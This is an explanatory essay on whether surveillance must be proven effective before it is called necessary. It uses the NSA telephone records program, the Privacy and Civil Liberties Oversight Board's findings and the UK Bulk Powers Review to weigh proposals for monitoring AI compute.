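# Must Surveillance Be Shown to Work Before It Is Called Necessary? From NSA Phone Records to the Monitoring of AI Compute

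## What compute monitoring is and what makes a measure necessary

Compute monitoring is any requirement or device that lets a government know who holds the chips used for artificial intelligence (AI), where those chips are, or what large computations they run. Its supporters reason that the most capable AI models need enormous amounts of computing power, or "compute", so a government that can track compute can see who is building such models. Compute monitoring is also a form of surveillance, and governments have had to defend earlier surveillance programs on their results. In January 2014 the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (the Board), an agency that reviews how counterterrorism programs affect privacy and civil liberties, reported on the National Security Agency's bulk collection of telephone records. It found that the program had made no concrete difference to any counterterrorism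 investigation involving a threat to the United States, and said that such an intrusive program needs strong evidence that it works. How far that standard applies to compute monitoring depends on what a government would collect, and about whom.

### Chips, clusters and training compute

An AI chip is a high-end processor for data centres. The type most associated with AI is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which was originally designed for drawing images. Researchers began using it for AI between about 2010 and 2012. Training is the stage in which a model learns from data by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, and it takes more computation than any other part of development. Developers link thousands of chips into a cluster that works as a single machine, usually in one data centre because communication between distant sites wastes time. Training compute is the total number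 of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

Several laws use the figure of 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). A single chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,000 years to do that many. A 2023 US reporting rule, described in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), applied to clusters faster than 10^20 operations a second, the combined speed of 100,000 such chips. At that speed, 10^26 operations would take about 12 days, but in practice they would take longer because clusters rarely reach their rated speed.

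Code, data and finished models are files that anyone who has them can copy and send abroad. Chips are physical goods, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, base their case for regulating compute on that difference. A large cluster fills a building and uses a lot of electricity, a seller can refuse to supply it, and a few companies dominate the key steps of making the chips. They add that compute can be "easily measured, reported, and verified", but Ansari's survey gives reason to doubt that it can be easily verified. The European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures that developers report about themselves, and none has an independent technical means of checking them. It is therefore easier to see the hardware than to check what it is doing. Sastry and colleagues also concede that some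 specialised models could be dangerous while using little compute, and monitoring large clusters would miss those.

### The forms of monitoring, from mild to intrusive

In the mildest form of compute monitoring, a developer reports to the government that it has trained, or plans to train, a model above a compute threshold, meaning an amount of training compute or a size of cluster above which legal duties apply. The government learns that a named company ran a job of a certain size at a certain time. Cloud providers, the firms that rent out computing power, can also make the report. The US Department of Commerce proposed this in January 2024 for foreign customers training large models that could aid malicious cyber activity. The report would have included the customer's name, address, source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*,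 a student note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, points out that the proposal left open how anyone would decide what a model was capable of, and that usage figures alone are not enough to determine this.

Identity checks reach further into a customer's affairs. They copy the "know your customer" rules that banks follow. Ansari says a provider would have to establish who ultimately owns the customer, who its key personnel are, and what it says it wants the computing power for. Such checks therefore name individuals before the customer has trained anything. Their weakness is that, without coordination between providers, a customer can split its work among several of them so that none sees the whole.

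A chip registry would list who owns which chips. It would reveal a company's total capacity, including machines in its own buildings that never appear in a cloud provider's billing records, but not how those machines are used. Location verification takes place after the sale. Inspectors visit, or trusted servers exchange timing signals with the chip to estimate its location. This mainly monitors buyers, resellers and data-centre operators, and it provides information about the movement of goods. Congress has considered making such checks compulsory through the Chip Security Act.

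Workload classification infers from a machine's measurements, such as power use and network traffic, whether it is training a model or doing other work. The government, or a provider acting for it, thus begins to learn what a customer is doing. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that providers already hold most of the necessary data, which they need for billing and running their machines, and that this data discloses nothing confidential. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work, and accuracy falls when a customer spreads training over several providers.

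To pick out AI training, the classifier has to examine the work of customers who are training nothing, and its accuracy figure doesn't measure that loss of privacy. If one job in a hundred is training and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job, then out of 10,000 jobs it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495. Looking only at very large jobs would remove most of those false alarms, though perhaps not the climate simulations and financial models that, as Ansari notes, can resemble AI training in their power use. No published study gives a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power consumption.

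Access to customers' data is the most intrusive form of monitoring. Heim and colleagues accept that a provider cannot currently confirm what kind of data a model was trained on, or whether its developer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data. That access would expose trade secrets, and it could expose people with no connection to the developer, since training data in medicine and finance often contains identifiable personal information. Engineers hope to avoid this problem with chips that count their own operations and report only the total, but Ansari estimates that such meters will take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it will take another four years before enough of them are in use.

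### Duties in force in December 2026

The United States has no general federal duty to report AI training runs. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required developers to report on training runs above a compute threshold and required reports on the largest computing clusters, but President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that runs to June 2026, found only a voluntary replacement, under which companies may let the government examine models before release. Export controls, a separate body of law, now include a rule on remote access to chips.

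In the European Union, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Lighter duties, on documentation and copyright, begin at 10^23 FLOP. CSIS lists both figures as current in June 2026. The EU's AI Office can also classify a model trained with less compute as a systemic risk. The Act allows the threshold to be changed but contains no formula for doing so, although the compute used to train leading models has been doubling about every six months.

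California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning, according to Center Forward (2026). Developers must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The disclosures required by the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), include a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. California thus uses compute to decide which developers have duties but leaves them to work out whether they have crossed the threshold. By January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, considering among other things whether outsiders could verify that a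 model falls under them.

New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to match California's law, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with a law of this kind. Congress could override all three laws. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a Senate draft that would also override them.

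The laws cover few models. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 FLOP and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The count includes only models whose compute outsiders can estimate, so the true number may well be higher.

None of these laws requires a cloud provider to identify its AI customers, classify their workloads or open their data, and none creates a chip registry. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of computing clusters to check their customers' identities, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. According to CSIS, European legislators never seriously considered extending duties to compute providers.

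### What privacy interests are at stake

Lu's note is the fullest treatment here of what the US Constitution would allow. It distinguishes records about computing from the content of the computing. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, does not protect the telephone numbers a person dials, because the caller gives them to the phone company. Lu expects courts to treat the amount of compute a customer buys, and the logs of its use, the same way. By this reasoning, the mildest forms of monitoring raise few constitutional problems.

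Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers encrypt what they store. They also sell "confidential computing", which shields data from the cloud operator even while the chips are processing it. A provider ordered to inspect such a workload might have to build a "backdoor", a way around its own protections. Lu raises two objections to forcing a provider to build one.

One rests on the Fourth Amendment. A company that scans its own systems for its own reasons is a private party, but if a law compels it to search customers' files, it may count as an agent of the government, and the constitutional limits on searches would then apply. Lu argues that customers who encrypt their data have a reasonable expectation that it will stay private. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption creates no such expectation, because it resembles translating a text into another language, which has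 never given a text constitutional protection. The courts have not settled the question for data in the cloud.

The other objection is that forcing a company to write a backdoor is compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. A 2016 dispute nearly tested this argument. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) demanded that Apple write software to open a gunman's iPhone, but it got into the phone by other means and the question went unanswered. Some scholars reply that such code is a working tool and expresses nothing. The compelled-speech objection seems the weaker of Lu's two arguments, since it depends on treating a security feature as a statement of the company's views.

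Lu gives effectiveness much more weight in judging a compulsory backdoor than in judging routine usage reports. A provider might object that the reports would not stop a determined foreign hacker, but Lu thinks a court would probably defer to the government anyway. For a compulsory backdoor, the court would apply its strictest test, and customers' ability to split a job into smaller pieces or do their own encryption would count heavily against the government. If Lu is right, the government needs better evidence for more intrusive measures. No court has yet ruled on a compute-monitoring law, though, and Lu also notes that the less information a regulator receives, the less useful the scheme may be.

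Bulk collection of telephone records covers everyone in a population, most of them suspected of nothing, whereas monitoring confined to large training runs would touch very few customers. Heim and colleagues mean those whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Most are companies, which have no friendships, illnesses or religion to reveal but do have business plans. The size and timing of a training run can tell a competitor how soon to expect a new model, so a government file of such runs would be worth stealing. Sastry and colleagues list leaks of commercial and strategic information among the main risks of governing compute, along with threats to personal privacy and a dangerous concentration of power. Stronger forms of monitoring would also affect individuals, such as owners named in identity checks, small customers whose work passes through a classifier, and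 patients whose records are in a training set.

### Suitability, necessity and proportionality

Human rights law, especially in Europe, commonly tests an intrusive measure in three parts. Suitability requires that the measure be able to advance its aim at all. Necessity requires that no less intrusive measure could achieve the aim as well, and stricter versions also require evidence that the measure works. Proportionality, in its narrow sense, requires that the benefit be worth the intrusion.

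A law might order cloud providers to classify every large workload so that the government can find undeclared training runs. The law is suitable if the classifier can find at least some of those runs. It fails the necessity test if billing records and identity checks would find just as many. It is proportionate if the runs it finds matter enough to justify examining everyone else's workloads. All three judgements require an estimate of how well the method performs, and the available figure for workload classification comes from customers who had no reason to hide what they were running.

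The Board could examine case files from the phone records program because it had been running for years, but most forms of compute monitoring have never operated. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes the same difficulty in AI policy generally, where governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work and those that wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. A strict demand for results could rule out any new measure, since one that has never run has none. Without such a demand, a government could call almost anything necessary by describing a grave enough danger. The question is whether a measure must be shown to work before anyone may call it necessary, and whether the government that wants the records, the companies that hold them or a reviewer independent of both must show it.

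## The NSA telephone records program and what the Board found

The telephone records program had been running for twelve years when the Board judged it. In October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence from electronic communications, to collect records of telephone and internet traffic in bulk. Landau and Lubin (2020) connect the collection of telephone records to an earlier failure, in which the NSA intercepted a call between an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen and a US number but did not recognise that one end was in the United States.

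The program operated solely under presidential orders for more than four years. In May 2006, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA court) approved it under Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The court works in secret and normally hears only the government's side. The public learned of the program on June 5, 2013, when *The Guardian* published the first of the documents leaked by NSA contractor Edward Snowden.

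### How the program worked

The Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) describes how the program worked. About every ninety days, the government asked the FISA court to renew it. The court then issued an order setting the rules and sent separate orders to individual telephone companies, which had to keep them secret. For the next ninety days, each company sent the NSA its new call records every day. A record gave the two telephone numbers and the date, time and length of the call. It did not include the callers' names, what they said or which mobile phone tower they had used, though the government could find a name through a reverse directory or a subpoena. Most of the records were of calls within the United States, including local calls.

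The NSA converted the records to a common format and kept them for five years. Analysts had to start each search from a "seed", usually a telephone number, and one of 22 designated officials first had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the seed was associated with a listed terrorist organisation. For example, two intelligence reports would together justify using a man's number as a seed if one showed that he had emailed a known terrorism suspect to further an attack and the other gave a telephone number he was believed to use. Approval lasted a year, or six months if the number's user was thought to be American. In 2012 the NSA used fewer than 300 seeds.

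From each seed the analysts worked outwards, a method known as contact chaining. The first hop returned every number that had been in contact with the seed, the second hop every number in contact with those, and the third hop every number in contact with the second group. If each number has *k* contacts and none of them overlap, the three hops return *k*, *k*² and *k*³ numbers. The Board used 75 contacts as its example:

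- the first hop returns 75 numbers
- the second returns 75 × 75 = 5,625
- the third returns 75 × 75 × 75 = 421,875.

An analyst could therefore see the complete calling records of more than 5,000 telephones because an official had suspected one of them. With 300 seeds a year, the third hop would reach over 120 million numbers. These figures are illustrative, since friends and relatives share contacts, which lowers the totals, and a busy number can have far more than 75 contacts.

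In 2012, the FISA court weakened the seed rule's protection by letting the NSA run the queries automatically for all approved seeds and put the results in a separate database, the "corporate store". Analysts could search that database for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, without reasonable suspicion about the number they typed in. The court's orders did not require an audit trail for those searches, and the five-year limit did not apply to the results.

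When a chain turned up something of interest, the NSA passed it to the FBI or another agency. Between May 2006 and May 2009, the NSA sent 277 reports containing about 2,900 telephone numbers. Those figures measure how many leads the program produced, but the government needed other evidence to show that the leads had changed an investigation.

### The claim of more than 50 disrupted plots

On June 18, 2013, soon after Snowden's leak, the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, told a House committee that the exposed programs had helped prevent more than 50 potential terrorist events around the world. His figure combined the telephone records program with another, run under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which collects the content of communications of foreigners abroad. The intelligence agencies compiled a list of 54 events in which they said one program or the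 other had "contributed to a success story". According to the Board, only 12 of the 54 involved Section 215.

Not all 54 events were plots. Some were cases of people sending money or other support to terrorist groups. When Senator Patrick Leahy pressed Alexander at a hearing in October 2013, he acknowledged this and agreed that only 13 of the events had some connection to the United States.

President Obama had meanwhile appointed five outside advisers, with access to classified material, to the Review Group on Intelligence and Communications Technologies. In December 2013 they concluded that the information from the telephone program "was not essential to preventing attacks", a passage the Cato Institute quotes in its case against the program. They thought investigators could have obtained the same information in time with ordinary, targeted orders. They recommended that the telephone companies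 or another private body hold the records instead of the government.

*Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* (January 2014), by Peter Bergen and three colleagues at New America, a research institute in Washington, started with terrorism cases rather than the government's successes. It covered 225 people charged in the United States since the September 11 attacks whom al-Qaeda or a like-minded group had recruited or inspired. The study used court records and news reports to classify what had first set off each investigation. Section 215 played an identifiable part in starting the investigations of at most four people, or 1.8%. The figure for Section 702 was 4.4%, and NSA surveillance under an unidentified authority accounted for another 1.3%. Informants, tips from families and communities, and other traditional methods started most of the rest.

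This design avoids relying on examples the government picked, but it has weaknesses. The researchers could not tell from public records how more than a quarter of the investigations began, and those records might well omit a secret tip. They also counted only what started an investigation, so they would have missed telephone records that helped later. The Board could fill some of those gaps because it could read the classified files.

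### The twelve cases

Board members and staff studied the twelve Section 215 cases through classified documents and briefings, and asked the agencies follow-up questions. The agencies also checked the draft for factual errors before publication. For each case, the Board asked what the telephone records had achieved and whether investigators could have achieved it with a narrower request. It wanted to identify the program's counterfactual contribution, meaning the results that investigators would not have obtained, or not in time, without it.

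The FBI could demand a suspect's call records from a telephone company with a subpoena, or with a national security letter, which needs no judge's approval. Bulk collection had three advantages over these narrower requests. It gave results almost instantly, while a subpoena might take days or longer. It reached back five years, while federal rules required companies to keep records for only 18 months. And it showed the contacts of a suspect's contacts, even when nothing about the people in between looked suspicious. The Board accepted that these capabilities were real and looked for cases where they had produced results.

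The Board sorted the twelve cases by the kind of value the records provided. A case could fit more than one category, so the counts add up to more than twelve.

| What the telephone records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Indicated that a foreign suspect or plot had no US contacts | 5 |
| Helped investigators rank leads in an urgent investigation | 4 |
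| Helped identify an unknown suspect | 1 (arguably) |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Directly contributed to discovering a plot | 0 |
| Directly contributed to disrupting a plot | 0 |

The best-known case was the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway, which intelligence officials cited repeatedly, according to a statement in Senate Judiciary Committee records. The NSA had intercepted emails in which someone in the United States asked an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan how to mix explosives. The FBI used a national security letter to identify the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and followed him to New York. Zazi discovered he was being watched, gave up the plan and flew home, where agents arrested him.

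Email surveillance had uncovered that plot. The Board found that the telephone program's one concrete result was a previously unknown number used by Adis Medunjanin, an accomplice the FBI had already identified by other means. Agents arrested him in January 2010, four months after the plot was discovered, so the program's speed made no apparent difference.

Two other prominent cases followed the same pattern. Investigators found the suspects without Section 215, and the NSA then supplied telephone numbers that matched those the FBI had obtained itself. One case concerned a group in the very early stages of planning to bomb the New York Stock Exchange. The other concerned David Coleman Headley, a Chicago man who had plotted to attack a Danish newspaper and helped organise the 2008 attack in Mumbai. Three more cases, which the Board did not name, were similar.

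In the last five cases, the records helped rule out a link between a foreign plot and the United States. The Board accepted that this "peace of mind" had some value, since it let investigators concentrate on real threats. But it doubted that this could justify collecting everyone's telephone records, because these cases by definition involved no domestic threat.

### The Moalin case

The program's strongest case was that of Basaaly Moalin. In 2007 the NSA was tracking a number in Somalia associated with al-Shabaab, a terrorist organisation, and found an indirect connection to a number in San Diego. It told the FBI, which realised that the San Diego number was already linked to its open investigations. The FBI identified the user as Moalin, whom it had investigated some years earlier before closing the case for lack of information. It reopened the case, and in 2013 a jury convicted him and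 three other men of providing money to al-Shabaab.

The Board credited the NSA's tip with prompting the FBI to look at the number, but thought the FBI might well have noticed it anyway as a common link between open investigations. It also doubted that finding the connection required bulk collection, since the NSA had started from one known foreign number. But it conceded that conventional methods might have been slower or less likely to succeed. That concession matters because chaining over several hops can find an indirect connection that a request for one number's direct contacts can miss. In *Statement of David Medine*, Medine (2014), the Board's chairman, told the House Judiciary Committee that in this case the program had "arguably contributed" to identifying one unknown suspect, who had not been planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found without the program.

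Later evidence made even this example look weaker. Bergen and his colleagues pointed out that the FBI waited two months after the tip to begin monitoring Moalin's telephone, which undercuts the argument that the program was valuable for its speed. In 2020 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Moalin* that the bulk collection had broken the law, but it upheld the convictions because the government had not needed the telephone records to justify the wiretap. The judges added that if officials' public statements had given a different impression, the classified record did not support it.

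### What the Board concluded

The Board's central finding, based on these cases and its briefings, was that the program had made no concrete difference to any investigation "involving a threat to the United States". The Board knew of no case in which the program had directly contributed to discovering an unknown plot or disrupting an attack. In seven years of operation under Section 215, the program had arguably identified one unknown suspect. It had been useful mainly for providing extra leads on suspects investigators already knew, though these largely duplicated the FBI's own work, and for ruling out links between foreign plots and the United States.

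The Board did not find the program useless. Its finding covered only cases "involving a threat to the United States", so the records may still have been useful in the five cases where they gave reassurance. Still, the government itself had chosen the twelve cases as successes, so any bias in the selection should have favoured the program.

Officials had also argued that the program would have exposed the September 11 plot. One of the hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had called the safe house in Yemen from San Diego in early 2000, and the NSA had listened without knowing where he was. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and a member of the President's Review Group, wrote in December 2013 that the program would "likely have prevented 9/11". The Board disagreed, because the NSA already knew the safe house's number and the government could have asked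 American telephone companies for any calls to or from it. The CIA also knew that al-Mihdhar had a US visa but had not told the FBI. In the Board's view, the agencies had failed to share and use the information they had, and collecting the whole country's call records was unnecessary.

This reading is the more persuasive one, but it assumes that someone would have thought to make the request. A bulk database makes such a search easy, and Morell argues, in part, that analysts run more searches when they are easy. But in the twelve cases from 2006 onwards, the Board found little sign that this convenience had changed a result.

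### The standard the Board applied

The Board's conclusion depended on how much evidence it demanded. It asked whether less intrusive means could achieve comparable results, and whether any value unique to the program outweighed the harm to privacy and civil liberties. It did not consider some value enough to justify a program. The Board's two questions are close to the tests of necessity and proportionality in human rights law, although it presented them as a matter of policy.

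The Board judged the program's harm to privacy and civil liberties to be serious. A list of calls can show that someone telephoned a suicide prevention line, or called an HIV testing service, then a doctor, then a health insurer within the same hour. Five years of such lists can reveal a person's relationships and habits. The Board also expected some people to stop calling journalists, advocacy groups or lawmakers if they knew the government was keeping a record. Greenpeace had told a court that it could no longer promise confidentiality to people who contacted it. The Board saw no evidence that the NSA had deliberately misused the records, but the agency had repeatedly violated the program's rules by accident. In 2009 the FISA court found that the NSA's systems had never been adequately designed to follow those rules.

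The Board wrote, "Any governmental program that entails such costs requires a strong showing of efficacy," and found that this program fell short. It also said that the burden was on the program's defenders to show that it worked. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks, had recommended in 2004 that the executive branch bear the burden of proof for retaining a power and explain that the power "actually materially enhances security".

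The Board expected stronger evidence for programs that intruded more on privacy. It wrote that if the implications for privacy had been minor, the government's evidence "might perhaps" have been enough to keep the program in case it proved valuable later. By that reasoning, a government would need less evidence to require reports on a few very large AI training runs than to inspect the data of every cloud customer.

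The 9/11 Commission's rule concerns powers that a government wants to keep, and compute monitoring would mostly be new. But the Board also advised that any successor to the telephone program should be far narrower, and that the government should demonstrate that the successor's effectiveness "will clearly outweigh" the intrusion. The future tense implies that this burden of proof applies to new programs too. The Board did not say what evidence could meet it before a program begins.

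Only three of the five members recommended ending the program or found that Section 215 did not authorise it, according to Just Security's *PCLOB Releases Report, Recommends Government End §215 Program*. Rachel Brand considered the actual intrusion small and thought the records might prove critical in a future attack. Elisebeth Collins Cook thought the majority defined usefulness too narrowly, but she agreed that the government had "failed to demonstrate" that the program, as then designed, justified its risks to privacy. Four of the five members therefore thought the government had not justified the program as it stood, though they disagreed about whether to fix it or end it. All five supported immediate restrictions, including a two-hop limit and a shorter, three-year storage period.

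### How the program ended

The program continued for almost two years after the Board's report. Obama announced changes on January 17, 2014, six days before the report came out, but he already knew what was in it because the Board had briefed his staff in December, sent a near-final draft on January 3 and met with him on January 8. The NSA went on receiving the same records from the same companies, but a FISA court judge now had to approve each seed except in an emergency, and analysts could follow only two hops. If each number has 75 contacts, dropping the third hop cuts the numbers reached from each seed from more than 420,000 to about 5,700.

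In March 2014 the administration proposed leaving the records with the telephone companies, and said it needed legislation to do this. Meanwhile it kept asking the FISA court for renewals, and the court granted them through 2014 and into 2015. A reform bill failed in the Senate in November 2014. In January 2015 the Board reported that the government had still not carried out its main recommendation, although the executive branch could have ended the collection by not applying for another renewal.

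In December 2013 one federal judge found the program likely unconstitutional, and another upheld it eleven days later. On May 7, 2015, a federal appeals court overturned the second ruling in *ACLU v. Clapper*. The court held that Section 215, which covered records "relevant" to an investigation, did not authorize collecting the calling records of nearly everyone in the country. The Board's majority had made the same argument. The court did not decide whether the program was constitutional, and its decision did not depend on whether the program worked. It declined to halt the program immediately because Congress was debating the program's future.

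Section 215 was due to expire on June 1, 2015, and it lapsed briefly before Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act on June 2. President Obama signed the Act the same day. It barred the government from using its business records power for bulk collection and required a specific search term, such as a telephone number, for each request. After a 180-day transition, the NSA stopped collecting the records in bulk at the end of November 2015.

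Landau and Lubin attribute the change in the law to Snowden's disclosures and the public controversy that followed. That seems right, but the expiry date also mattered, because supporters of the program had to win a vote to keep it. The findings of the Board and the Review Group probably made that harder by undermining the claim that ending bulk collection would lead to deaths. But the FISA court kept renewing the program after both reports, and the appeals court ruled on other grounds, so the finding that the program had achieved little was only one of several reasons the collection ended.

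### The narrower program of 2015 to 2019

In the USA FREEDOM Act, Congress created a smaller call records program in which the telephone companies kept their own databases and the NSA requested records within two hops of an approved number. According to the Board's *Report on the Government's Use of the Call Detail Records Program* (2020), the government first had to persuade a FISA court judge that there was reasonable suspicion linking the number to international terrorism. Preparing an application often took days or weeks, but in an emergency the Attorney General could authorise collection and seek the court's approval within seven days.

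Once it had approval, the NSA searched the data it already held for numbers in contact with the seed. It sent the seed and those contacts to the telephone companies, which returned the matching call records. When one company's records showed a new direct contact of the seed, the NSA's system automatically sent that number to the other companies to get its contacts too. The exchange continued until the order ended, up to 180 days.

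Although targeted, the program still collected a great deal. In 2018 the government obtained 14 court orders, which yielded more than 434 million records from about 19 million telephone numbers. An unknown number of those records were duplicates. That is roughly 1.4 million telephone numbers per order, far more than the 5,625 in the Board's earlier example. Some orders may have covered several seeds, and some numbers on the chains must have had a great many contacts. By the reasoning in a statement published with the Board's report, most of the 19 million numbers belonged to people two steps removed from the original suspect.

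The new program's results were little better than the old one's. It cost about $100 million from 2015 to 2019, according to Savage (2020) in the *New York Times*. Analysts used it after attacks such as the 2016 shooting at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando, and over four years they cited its records in 15 intelligence reports. Only two of those reports gave the FBI information it did not already have. One led the FBI to vet a person and take no further action. The other concerned a telephone number already known to the authorities and led them to open a foreign intelligence investigation. The program cost an average of nearly $7 million per report, or $50 million for each report that told the FBI something new. Those averages do not measure the importance of the investigation, which the newspaper described as the program's only significant one in a passage reproduced by Security Boulevard (2020).

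Beginning in 2016, the NSA also found that some of the records it had received were wrong. Its software checked whether each incoming record looked plausible, for example whether the date field contained a date, but could not verify that the call had taken place. In several cases, the NSA's systems had used incorrect first-hop numbers to request second-hop records, and so had collected the records of people with no connection to the suspect. The agency sent the FISA court about a dozen notices of such problems and other breaches. The Board judged all of these incidents accidental.

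The NSA deleted the program's call records in 2018 and again in 2019, except for data it had already used in intelligence reports. It suspended collection in early 2019. The Director of National Intelligence told Congress that the agency had weighed the program's intelligence value against its costs and problems with compliance and data quality. This time no court or legislature had forced the decision. The program's legal authority expired on March 15, 2020, and Congress did not renew it.

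## How reviewers judge whether surveillance made a difference

To find the phone records program's counterfactual contribution, the Board had to compare what happened in twelve cases with what would have happened if nobody had collected the records. Reviewers can't observe the second outcome, so they have to estimate it. Suppose an agency solves 100 cases in a year and uses a database in 60 of them. In 45 of those 60, an ordinary request to a telephone company would have produced the same information on the same day. In another ten, the request would have taken a week, but the delay would not have mattered. The database's counterfactual contribution is the remaining five cases. The agency could truthfully say that it used the database in 60% of its successes, even though the database changed the result in only 5% of them.

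### Use, citations and testimony

Agencies often cite how much they use surveillance data as evidence of its value. *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (Anderson, 2016), which the British government commissioned, says that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, made 20,042 applications in 2015 to examine communications data obtained in bulk. That figure shows that officers relied on the database, but not how many of their inquiries would have ended differently if they had asked companies for individual records instead.

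Another common measure is the number of intelligence reports that cite the data. In 2025, 63% of the articles in the President's Daily Brief, the US president's intelligence summary, contained information the NSA had collected under Section 702, according to the Board's staff report, *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). An article counts towards the 63% even if the information was a minor detail or another source had already supplied the same fact.

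Officials also testify that a tool is vital. One passage of the staff report says the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, told Congress in March 2025 that Section 702 information "was responsible for" 90% of the agency's successful interdictions of synthetic drugs. Another passage says the information was credited with "supporting" 90% of them. The first wording implies that the information made a difference to those interdictions, while the second implies only that it was used. Officials know their own work better than outsiders do, but reviewers who examine the cases may find that a tool contributed much less than officials said, as happened with General Alexander's claim about more than 50 terrorist events.

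### The Bulk Powers Review

In 2016 the UK Parliament was considering the Investigatory Powers Bill, which set out the surveillance powers of MI5, the foreign intelligence service MI6 and the communications agency GCHQ. The opposition wanted an independent assessment of the bulk powers, and the government gave the task to David Anderson, a barrister who was then the official reviewer of the country's terrorism laws. He reached a verdict on each of four powers.

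| Power | What the agencies do | Verdict on the operational case |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk interception | Collect communications in transit, mainly those of people overseas, then filter and search them | Proven |
| Bulk acquisition | Obtain data from communications companies on who contacted whom, when and where | Proven |
| Bulk personal datasets | Keep and search databases about large numbers of people | Proven |
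| Bulk equipment interference | Hack into many devices, often before knowing which ones belong to suspects | "Distinct (though not yet proven)" |

Anderson asked whether a power had made "a significant contribution" at any of three stages of the agencies' work: identifying a threat, understanding it and acting on it. The agencies had agreed on this description of their work at his request. He thought it too simple to require that a power alone had led to an arrest or stopped an attack, because investigators nearly always combine several sources. He also asked whether less intrusive methods could have achieved the same result. He put the burden of proof on the government and did not assume that earlier favourable reviews were right.

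Anderson's team examined about 60 case studies, read intelligence reports written at the time and questioned about 85 officials. GCHQ supplied 13 cases on bulk interception. For nine of them, the team questioned people involved and read the underlying documents. It could do neither for the other four, although Anderson already knew of two from an earlier review.

He also asked for internal papers on how useful the powers were, including any that hurt the agencies' case. The agencies handed them over unredacted, and some of the papers described failures. These papers are better evidence than a presentation prepared for a reviewer, because staff wrote many of them to set their own priorities.

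In one case, kidnappers took hostages in Afghanistan. GCHQ used communications data from bulk interception to find the hostages within 72 hours, and the content of intercepted messages then revealed an immediate threat to their lives. A military team rescued them. GCHQ said it could not have intercepted the kidnappers with a warrant aimed at a particular person or device, because of the kidnappers' location. Anderson concluded that without bulk interception, one or more hostages would very probably have died before a rescue.

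After terrorist attacks in France, the agencies used bulk interception to sort through about 1,600 leads. Asking foreign companies for the data would have taken much longer, if the companies had cooperated at all. The advantage was smaller in a child abuse case, where GCHQ accepted that targeted requests could have produced some of the same results. Across all four powers, Anderson judged that other methods could not have matched the bulk power's contribution in the great majority of cases.

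Anderson did not ask whether the money would have done more good spent on armed police or on protecting likely targets. He had no evidence on those alternatives and considered the choice political. This leaves out part of the counterfactual, since without bulk powers the agencies would have used their staff and money elsewhere. William Binney, a former technical director at the NSA, had gone further and told Parliament that bulk collection leads to deaths by overwhelming analysts with data. Anderson's team questioned GCHQ about this, studied how it filters what it collects, and saw no sign that the collection was counterproductive.

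### Judging a power nobody had used

Anderson had no record of bulk equipment interference to examine because the power had never been used. He wrote that if the agencies could not show that an existing power had ever succeeded, they would have failed to prove its usefulness. An untried power would automatically fail that test, so he relied on indirect evidence.

He began with the decline of existing methods. The agencies told his team that about half of internet traffic and all email from the major providers were encrypted, which made interception less useful. He then looked at the closest power already in use, hacking under targeted warrants, which contributed to about a fifth of GCHQ's intelligence reports and more than a third of its higher-grade intelligence. Some of these operations were already large. In two of them, GCHQ identified extremists in Syria, where the only alternative,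 human agents, would have been slower and too dangerous.

Anderson still needed a reason why targeted warrants would not be enough. Before approving one, a minister must be able to foresee how far the operation will intrude on people's privacy. GCHQ expected that, as devices became more anonymous, it would know too little about some of them to predict the intrusion. It gave hypothetical examples, which Anderson thought plausible but less valuable than real ones. GCHQ had also argued for more hacking in its internal business cases since 2012, well before the Bill, so it had not invented the need to win the argument in Parliament. Anderson concluded that the agencies had made their case "in principle" and that there would probably be real situations with no effective alternative.

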